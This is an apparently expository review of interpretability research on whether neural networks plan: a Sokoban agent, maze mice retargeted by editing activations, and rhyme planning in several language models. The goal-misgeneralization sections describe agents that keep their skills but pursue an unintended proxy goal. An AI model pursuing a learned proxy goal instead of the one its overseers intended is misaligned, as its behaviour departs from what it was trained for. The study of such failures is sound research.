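The mechanism explains how the network finds a route for a box, but not how it decides which box to move when. Sometimes the agent pushes one box part of the way, moves a second box, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how the network times these switches. This is a significant gap because the difficulty of a Sokoban level often lies in the order of the pushes, as in the corridor levels Bush and colleagues designed.

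Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also make the network choose a different plan, even when the change does not affect which plan is best. The researchers have no explanation for this sensitivity. They also tried several standard methods for automatically finding the important parts of a network, but these did not work well on the DRC, so much of the account is based on inspecting channels and kernels by hand.

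## Changing where a maze-solving network wants to go

Editing the Sokoban network's plans changed the routes of the agent and the boxes, but not the goal of any level. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* points out that Sokoban itself makes it infeasible to give that network a new goal. Retargeting is easier to test in a network that guides a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, because the cheese can lie on any open square. Researchers found activations in this network that track the cheese's location, and by editing them they could often send the mouse somewhere else.

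### Learning to go to the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play simple video games and then changed the games. In one game, a mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a randomly generated maze and earns a reward for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still found its way through new mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

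This is called goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in unfamiliar situations but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. A mouse that got stuck or wandered about would have shown a failure of capability instead. The mouse was correctly rewarded only for reaching the cheese. But going to the corner earned the same reward in every training maze, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

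It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn in such cases. Langosco and colleagues trained another mouse to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that agents in similar mazes usually generalized by shape instead.

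More varied training helps. In a platform game where the coin normally lay at the far right, Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much better at going for the coin. But if such levels are too rare, training may hardly penalize the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a short argument. Suppose the total reward in a maze runs from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction *α* of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most *α* on average. If training can end with any network that scores within *ε* of the best possible, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, then training can produce a mouse that ignores the cheese.

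Their remedy is to keep choosing training mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is far from the corner, so it soon gets a lot of practice on those mazes. In their experiments, methods based on this idea led to misgeneralization less often than standard training, but did not always prevent it.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

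Langosco and colleagues also trained versions of the maze network with the cheese at a random spot in a larger region around the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the version with a 5 × 5-square region. This network has 15 convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, and 3.5 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the Sokoban network. It receives a picture of the whole maze and has no memory, so it computes each move from scratch.

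When the cheese lies outside the training region, this mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes heads for the corner, and occasionally reaches neither. To find out what determines where it goes, Mini and colleagues studied decision squares, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. They generated 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region.

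The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting this outcome would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. The table shows how well the model did when the researchers left out one of the distances.

| Distance left out | Accuracy |
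|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Decision square to the cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| Decision square to the cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most in whether the mouse goes to the cheese. In an earlier online write-up with the same title as the paper, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) show a mouse that takes a four-square detour for cheese in one maze but doesn't take a two-square detour in another, where the cheese is further from the corner.

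The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is odd because the mouse can't walk through walls, so an agent that wanted its reward as soon as possible would care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues think the mouse is more strongly drawn to cheese that looks close in the picture, even if the route is long. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two, and the researchers are more cautious about it than about the effect of the number of steps. Straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. Among 12 other versions of the network, the straight-line effect was zero in three and reversed in one.

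Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. In the comments on the online write-up, one of the researchers added that the network must have learned more than "go to the corner", since the cheese was usually a few squares away from the corner in training. The researcher took this as support for shard theory, the hypothesis that training gives an agent a collection of goals, each active in certain situations, rather than one fixed objective.

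However, a single rule with two parts might explain the behavioural data about as well. A mouse that heads up and right until the cheese is close, then goes to the cheese, would collect the full reward in training. It would also tend to miss cheese far from the corner.

The preference for the corner may be left over from early training. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a follow-up study of the same network, speculates that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn about the cheese, and that training stopped once it succeeded every time, before the first habit had gone. Brown and Young have since found a similar effect in agents trained to reach one coloured shape and then a different one. After the second stage of training, the agents still favoured features of the first shape. Their preferences were also fairly consistent. The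 researchers gave each object a single score for how much an agent favoured it. In 89.7% of pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Such scores summarize behaviour, though, and an agent can fit them without representing any score internally.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

To find out how the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. They moved the cheese around and found 11 channels in which a patch of positive activations moved with it, most clearly in channel 55.

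A channel that follows the cheese might also carry other information, such as the position of walls. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a run on a second maze and checked whether the most likely move at the decision square changed. If the channels matter only because they mark the cheese, the move should stay the same when the second maze has the cheese in the same place, even if its walls are different.

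Across 200 mazes, the mouse's move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the move mainly by carrying the position of the cheese. They must also carry something else, since the move sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

The result was less clear-cut in a second measurement, where the researchers averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random.

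| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese at a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a difference only for the first group, as expected. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing those channels disturbed the mouse more than replacing the others. Turner found these results somewhat weaker than they should have been if the channels encoded only the cheese. The changes were all small, partly because the average includes many corridor squares, where the mouse has only one sensible move.

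### Moving the target by changing one activation

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, then writing a false position into that channel should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues changed one of 32,768 activations, located in channel 55, to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. They left the network's weights unchanged. The mouse often went to the place that corresponded to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese.

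To measure how well this works across a whole maze, they needed a score that would be comparable for near and distant squares. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path leads from the start to any square. If the mouse takes the correct step at each point on a path of *t* steps with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ, the score is their geometric mean:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

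For example, a square might be five steps from the mouse. Four of the steps run along corridors, where the mouse goes the right way with probability 0.9. The fifth is at a junction, where it does so with probability 0.2. The chance that it walks straight to the square is 0.9⁴ × 0.2 = 0.131, and the score is 0.131^(1/5) = 0.67. If an edit raises the probability at the junction to 0.8, the chance rises to 0.525 and the score to 0.88.

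In the example, the mouse walks straight there about one time in eight, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that it gets there two times in three. Easy steps along corridors keep the score high even when the mouse usually takes the wrong turn at the one junction that matters.

The researchers removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. On a ten-step path with the same probability at every step, that increase roughly doubles the mouse's chance of walking straight to the target, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

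Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also follows the cheese in ways they did not find. That is likely, but the edits may also imitate real cheese poorly. The researchers changed one activation per channel, whereas real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations in each channel.

The results also depend heavily on where the target is. The mouse is easiest to redirect to squares near its usual path to the top right corner, but those squares score well even without an edit because the mouse already passes through them. Edits still raised the score at every distance from that path. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed that edits would succeed about half the time for the top left corner and 14% of the time for the bottom right. The mouse often ignores real cheese in such places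 too, so an edit that acts through the same channels should have the same weakness.

### Hiding the cheese and strengthening the corner

The researchers also steered the mouse by adding and subtracting whole sets of activations. They made a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, keeping the mouse at the start both times, and taking the difference between the two sets of 32,768 activations. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step as the mouse moved.

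The subtraction necessarily reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese when the mouse is on the starting square, because of how the researchers calculated the vector. Its effect on other squares is less obvious because the activations change as the mouse moves. But in 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random changes of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent.

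Adding the cheese vector had no effect. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would stop the network from detecting the cheese, while adding it would change nothing because the network has already detected it. If this is right, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place, and the researchers found that it works when the two positions are within about two squares of each other. In many mazes, subtracting the vector also made the mouse behave exactly as it did when the cheese was removed. In a few it did not, so the explanation is incomplete.

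Turner then looked for a vector that would affect the mouse's attraction to the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more likely to go to the top right when an open path reaches that corner of the picture. Turner added such a path to a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the resulting "top-right vector" to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, including in some mazes where it would otherwise have stopped short. A vector from one maze often worked in another. However, one from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a large one, perhaps because the corner of a small maze is nearer the middle of the picture.

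Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why. But when the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and was drawn more strongly to the corner. This surprised them because the network had not been trained with either change. The result suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner somewhat separately, as we would expect if two influences compete to direct the mouse.

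### A goal, or a belief about the cheese?

A reader of the online write-up asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change an agent's belief about the cheese's location but not its desire for cheese. Channel 55 changes when the cheese moves, which fits the belief interpretation.

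A courier given a false address goes to the wrong house but still wants to deliver the parcel. A false belief is enough to redirect an agent that always uses the information in the same simple way. The reader doubted that false beliefs would be enough to control an agent that makes complicated plans, because nobody could work out which ones would make it, for example, put all the red balls in a blue basket.

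One of the researchers answered that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that normally coincides with the cheese, so changing the cheese's apparent position counts as changing the motivation. On this view, any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation individually. The researchers also answered that the channels seem to do different jobs. For example, editing channel 42 has a more local effect than editing channel 55, as if each channel starts a separate computation that favours the cheese under slightly different conditions. The researcher who gave the first answer agreed that editing beliefs would not be a practical way to control a much more capable agent, and was more interested in how training produces motivations.

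The first answer is mostly about how to use a word. The second is about the network, but it doesn't show that any channel encodes a goal, because several channels could encode the same belief and feed into different computations.

To test whether a channel encodes where the cheese is or where to go, researchers would need an agent that uses the position of the cheese in more than one way. Suppose a mouse learned to approach cheese in mazes with a green border and avoid it in mazes with a red border. Writing a false position into the channel should make the mouse avoid that place in a red maze if the channel encodes where the cheese is, but approach it in both kinds of maze if the channel encodes where to go. The network that Mini and colleagues studied used the position of the cheese only to go there, so their edits cannot show which of the two a channel encodes.

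Another reader proposed subtracting the cheese vector at other layers, which needs no new training. At the first layer, the subtraction simply removes the cheese from the picture. The reader expected it to keep working in layers that still interpret the picture, and to stop working where the network begins to plan its moves. The test would help show where the network turns information about the cheese into a choice of direction, but not whether it has a separate representation of wanting cheese.

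The evidence so far fits a belief about where the cheese is better than a desire for cheese, especially since subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese. The network is still partly retargetable in the sense used for the warehouse cart, whose replaceable part was only a stored position. Researchers can change the destination and the mouse finds its way there, at least in some parts of the maze. But they have not shown that they can make it seek a different kind of object.

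### A movable target without a search

Being able to move a network's target is not evidence that the network searches, since a guided missile that steers by a formula can also be given a new target. Langosco and colleagues similarly say that goal misgeneralization can occur in a network that runs no optimization of its own, and that their experiments do not show such optimization.

The mazes do not require much search either. Each square can be reached by only one path, so the network never has to compare two routes to the same place. The small maze network that fills in dead ends finds such paths with a local rule, without evaluating alternatives.

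*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer, where the network should already have converted the cheese's position into a choice of move. High total activation in channel 121 goes with moving up, and high activation in channel 73 with moving right. When the cheese was in the training region and channel 121's total was high, the path to the cheese almost always led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the mazes where the total was high, but that was usually the wrong way.

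The follow-up then edited channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, and the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. Based on this result, it proposed that many components each push for a particular direction, some because of the cheese and some because of the corner, and that the strongest total push decides the move. This is closer to a vote than to a search, but it leaves open how the components compute which direction leads to the cheese in a maze the network has never seen. Any search would have to happen in that computation.

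A researcher who worked on the network argued in an online discussion that it almost certainly does not contain an explicit search algorithm such as A*, because search is awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. The difficulty is probably that each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance and a network without memory cannot run the same layer again, so every further round of search would need more layers. The researcher also doubted that the network's small size explains why it ignores the cheese, since a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer learned the training task just as well.

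The argument makes search unlikely here but does not exclude it. The Sokoban network is also convolutional, and it compares routes, though it can run its layers repeatedly and keep the results. A conventional Sokoban network that cannot do this still formed a readable map of future moves. Nobody has reported looking for such a map in the maze network. The studies have found a representation of the destination but not yet of the steps in between, so on present evidence the network has not met even the standard for look-ahead.

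### An agent with several targets

A master's student at the University of Cape Town later asked how a network chooses among several targets. The student trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, on a maze game in which the agent collects blue, green and red keys in that order, opening a lock with each, and then reaches a gem.

In this network, the same channels responded to all four objects, so it had no equivalent of the cheese channels. The channels' average activation depended on which object was present. To test whether this average affected the agent's choice, the student built a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any object. Without intervention, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When the student added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the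 red key in 52% of runs.

The student explains this by a mechanism called spatial gating. In some channels, activations are strongly negative in regions the agent has not yet visited. When the agent collects an object, the activations in that region rise to near zero. In one episode, a channel's average activation rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 by the end. Adding a constant to the whole layer may therefore make the network respond as if the agent had already collected the blue key. This does not explain why subtracting a constant should send the agent to the red key.

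For a more direct test, the student zeroed the activations in three arms of the cross. The agent went to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the other three. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels in a region was enough to keep the agent out of it, whichever object was there.

These marks look more like a goal than channel 55 does, because they seem to show where the agent still has to go and they fade once it has been there. But the test with zeros has the same weakness as the cheese vector. Setting activations to zero in one arm could send the agent elsewhere by removing either the mark that makes the arm worth visiting or the network's information that the arm contains anything at all. The student also studied only one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, so it is unclear whether other agents with several targets choose between them in the same way.

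## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

A language model may have a target word that it will write later, much as the maze network has a destination. Researchers have tested whether the model uses that word to choose the ones before it, mostly on rhyming couplets, which are two lines of verse whose last words rhyme.

The second line of a couplet has to make sense and end with a rhyme. A model could improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, when there might be no rhyming word that fits. Or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it. Either method can produce a good couplet, so the finished poem doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers can test for planning by intervening at the start of the line. If the model has already chosen a last word, suppressing that choice should change the ending and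 some of the words before it, whereas a model that improvises has no choice to suppress yet.

Training a model to predict the next word can reward this kind of foresight. In the online discussion *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a researcher from the first couplet experiment points out that even choosing between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows.

### "Rabbit" at the end of the first line

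That first experiment comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had improvised the second line.

Single activations are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model using 30 million features. Few features are active at any time, and many respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound. The researchers traced which features contributed to "rabbit" and drew the steps from the prompt to the output in a diagram called an attribution graph.

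The graph led back to the newline token, which marks the line break. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at that token, before the model had written any of the second line.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features. The model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and to write the rest of the line to suit it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. The early representation therefore affects both the last word (forward planning) and the words that lead to it (backward planning).

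The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected one for "green", trying this at each token in turn. The last word of the line changed only when they intervened at the newline before it. If the "green" feature simply made the model more likely to write "green" soon afterwards, injecting it later in the line should have worked at least as well.

Lindsey and colleagues injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The sample is small, and the 70% measures how reliably researchers can impose an ending, not how often the model plans one. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have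 missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not have planned.

The model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though "green" does not rhyme with "light". An agent that evaluated its plans might have noticed that the word didn't rhyme and dropped it, although a strong injection could override such a check. The model's behaviour on the original couplet is closer to search, since it represented two candidate words at once and suppressing one made the other more likely. But the experiment does not show that the model compared the lines each candidate would lead to.

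Anthropic researchers later repeated the experiment on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The description of the activation at the newline token mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then turned both the original and the edited description back into activations. They steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two.

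This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. Some lines were odd, including one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. The experiment supports the earlier result but is not fully independent of it, because Opus 4.6's original second line matched Haiku's word for word. Anthropic had published that line in March 2025, so the newer model may have learned it from its training data.

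### One graph for each prompt

An attribution graph explains one output for one prompt. Researchers need a new graph for each couplet, and they have to label and group the features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The rabbit couplet therefore shows that planning can happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how common it is.

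The graphs also describe a substitute for the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, calls this a replacement model because the transcoder's features replace some of the original components. The transcoder reproduces those components imperfectly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. Interventions on the real model are therefore better evidence than the graphs.

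Another gap is that the method takes as given the model's attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens. In the couplet, it can trace information about the rhyme from "grab it" to the line break, but it can't explain why the model attended to "grab it". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later developed a way to explain attention weights through features and add these explanations to the graphs.

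### A strict test on a small model

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so other researchers turned to models whose weights anyone can download. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* replaced the inspection of single graphs with a partly automated test. It counts a model as planning for a later token if some earlier feature meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** the later token is among those that the feature most strongly promotes.
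- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one of the tokens in between, and removes the later token from the output.

If a feature promotes the later token but has an effect only just before that token appears, the test counts this as improvisation.

The researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, which generated "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, where the model seems to have combined the sound of the first line with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab".

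The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote computer code. Of 60 short Python problems that the model could solve, the test labelled 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation, and 36 as neither. In one problem, the model must sort a list of pairs by their second element. When it writes the comma after the list's name, a feature already promotes the "1" that will later select the second element. If that feature is suppressed, the model closes the bracket instead, and the program fails.

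Some of these labels are doubtful. In a problem whose solution is the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, the test traces the plan for the "2" to the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the problem description. The model could hardly have worked out a formula by then. The feature may promote "2" incidentally and matter for some other reason. The researchers found other features that met both criteria but mostly promoted tokens unrelated to the task.

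The model's base version, from before Google trained it to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In the formula problem, it had features for both the "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right answer. Instruction training may therefore help a model settle on the right target, though the evidence for this is only a handful of cases.

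### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten rhyme sounds, with 85 lines per sound for building steering vectors and 20 for testing. To steer a model from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they computed

*v* = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ain" lines − average activations for "-ick" lines)

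and added *v* to the activations on a single token. They tried the last word of the first line and the newline token, and used whichever position and layer worked best.

After a line ending in "brick", one model normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards an "-ain" rhyme, it favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring". Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as each model rhymed without steering, except in a few models that rhymed poorly. Maar and colleagues count this as successful forward planning.

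To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues checked whether the second line leads to its rhyme without help from the first. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" or another "-ick" word more often than chance, the line must make that rhyme more likely. All 23 models passed this test. Steered lines also led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the old one. The researchers conclude that planning is universal in these models, from 1 billion parameters up.

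Steering on the last word worked in every model, but steering on the newline token had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers found two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information to later words. In the four couplets they examined, patching in only the outputs these heads produce under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they influence word choice mainly near the end of the second line.

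### Choosing "a" or "an"

Planning one word ahead is easier to test than planning a whole line. Maar and colleagues wrote questions that suggest one of two nouns, such as "eye" or "heart", and steered each model towards the other noun at the question mark. In all 23 models, this also shifted the choice of article towards the one that fits the new noun, with more "a" and less "an" when that noun began with a consonant. The attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma2 9B contributed little here, so the two tasks seem to use different circuits.

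Hanna and Ameisen applied a stricter standard to Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. They tested whether models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters would write the correct article without steering in sentences such as the one about the accountant. All the models usually got "a" right. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always wrote "a", the more common article.

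The models of intermediate size still had a rudimentary planning mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen took cases where a model had failed and multiplied the features for the planned noun by five. This made "an" much more probable, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not help.

The researchers tested the simpler explanation that the feature for "accountant" directly makes "an" more likely. They held the model's other features fixed, so that only the direct effect remained. The feature's effect on "an" became much weaker, which suggests that the noun's features work largely through other features that promote the article.

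Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single phrase. That explanation fits less well with sentences such as "there is 1 dog", where the larger models also chose the verb to match the number that followed. Smaller models could work out the number but did not use it when choosing the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

### Fetching the rhyme late in the line

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning when they moved on to couplets. They gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest they steered, rhymed about 60% of the time. Its attribution graphs showed little preparation at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound, which then promoted a suitable last word.

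To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and injected those for a new one. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the representation at the end of the first line influences a word that comes much later.

Their test for backward planning used two versions of the second line, the original and one the model had written under steering, each without its last word. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme while writing the steered version, that rhyme should have been more likely after it than after the original. With steering still on, the new rhyme was about equally likely after either version. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but those changes did not clearly lead to the new ending.

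With steering off, the model returned to the old rhyme nearly every time after the original line and about 60% of the time after the steered one. This difference looks like some backward planning, but Hanna and Ameisen had selected couplets in which the original line ended in a rhyme, which would make the first figure high in any case.

They did find planning over shorter distances in the larger models. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers injected such features while the model continued ordinary stories, it sometimes wrote phrases that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

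### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

Ma and Rui asked where the information about the rhyme is stored and whether the model uses it there. They trained linear probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models to predict the last word of the second line. In the larger models of all three families, a probe could predict the rhyme at the newline token. In Gemma-3, the probe did better at the newline than at the first word of the second line, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest.

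The look-ahead seen in rhyming verse is not a general ability. On average, the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the newline. In ordinary prose, probes trained to predict the word at that distance did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

The researchers then used activation patching on pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the activations at either the last word or the newline token with those from the other line, and counted how often the model switched to the other rhyme. The table shows the results of replacing the activations in every layer.

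| Model | Last word replaced | Newline token replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline token. A probe can succeed on the other 13 because the newline token attends to the word just before it and copies information about its sound. The words of the second line attend directly to the last word of the first line, so the models hardly use the copy at the newline.

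In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stops changing the rhyme at around layer 30 of 62, just as patching the newline starts to change it. Ma and Rui traced this handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ran the model with only the last word's activations replaced, saved the five heads' outputs at the newline token, and inserted those outputs into a normal run. This switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% when they replaced all of the newline token's activations in the most effective layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

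The estimates for Gemma-3-27B are rough because they come from five pairs of lines, but the contrast between the models is too large to be chance. Differences in tokenization do not explain it either. Gemma-3 treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens while the other two families merge them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them separate and show no handoff.

Ma and Rui measured the final rhyme but not the words leading to it. Their result shows that the model stores a rhyme at the line break and uses it later, which is a form of planning. It does not show that the model has chosen a particular word by then, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had, or that it writes the line to fit the rhyme.

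### Why the studies disagree about small models

The studies appear to contradict one another, in large part because they tested for planning in different ways. Maar and colleagues find planning in models with 1 billion parameters, while Ma and Rui find a working plan at the line break in only one model, which has 27 billion.

| Study | Where the researchers intervened | What they counted as planning | Result for small models |
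|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Features on any earlier token | Suppression removes the later word and changes words before it | No planning in the one couplet, some in code |
| Maar and colleagues | The last word or the newline, whichever worked better | The new rhyme appears, and the line leads to it without the first line | Planning in every model |
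| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | The new rhyme appears, and the new line makes it easier to reach | Some forward planning from 8 billion parameters, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | The last word and the newline, separately | Patching the newline changes the rhyme | No plan in use at the newline |

Where researchers intervene matters most. When they alter the activations on the last word of the first line, they may only be giving the model false information about its input. If the altered activations indicate that the line ended in "fear", even a model that improvises will rhyme with "fear" at the end of the next line. Ma and Rui therefore don't count this as a plan, whereas Maar and colleagues treat it as evidence of forward planning. Ma and Rui are right to be stricter, because the ending could also change if the model used the first line only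 when choosing the final word. Where the two studies used the same measure, both found that steering on the newline works in Gemma-3-27B but has little effect in Qwen3 and Llama.

An intervention can also come too late to test for planning. Jacopin tried to repeat the Claude experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026). In one Gemma example, injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost nothing to 46%, but only at the final token of the prompt. The prompt already contained all of the second line but its last word, so the experiment changed the model's choice of the next word. In a revision three months later, Jacopin reported that the same intervention at the line break had no effect in either model. This fits the finding that Gemma 2 2B improvised its couplet.

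The case for backward planning in small models therefore depends on the test in which Maar and colleagues hid the first line. That test is sensitive because the model can use only the unfinished second line. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model could get the rhyme from the first line regardless of what the second contained. This could hide a modest contribution from the words in the middle of the second line. Their negative result rules out strong backward planning in Qwen-3, but not a weak form.

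However, the more sensitive test is also easier to pass. It removes only the last word, so a model that starts a stock phrase just before the end, such as "in the night", will pass without planning the line. A model may also pass because the two lines share a subject. If the first line describes a storm, the second may well mention clouds, which makes "rain" a likely ending even if the model doesn't use the rhyme. The comparison with chance doesn't remove this effect, because it uses the average frequency of the other rhyme sounds.

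Both studies are consistent with the idea that many models prepare only the last few words of a line for the rhyme. The heads in Gemma2 9B matter mostly near the end of the line, and the Qwen-3 models retrieve the rhyme sound at about the same stage. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to prepare more of the line, since its choice of "rabbit" affected the line's structure several words before the rhyme.

The methods for finding a plan also differ. A search for features can miss a plan that the transcoder doesn't capture or that is spread across many features. Steering with averages captures whatever distinguishes two groups of lines, which may include their subjects as well as their sounds. A negative result from the first method and a positive result from the second can therefore both be correct for the same model.

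### What a shared test would need

A test that could settle the disagreement would run every method on the same models and couplets, and would need several controls:

- **Two words with the same rhyme.** Replacing "rabbit" with "habit" leaves the rhyme of the first line unchanged, so a new ending can't come from a false reading of that rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues came close to this when they suppressed "rabbit" and got "habit".
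- **Each position separately.** Researchers would intervene on the last word, the newline token and each word of the second line, and report all the results instead of the best one. They would also rewrite the last word in the prompt itself, to see how much a change of input alone does to the line.
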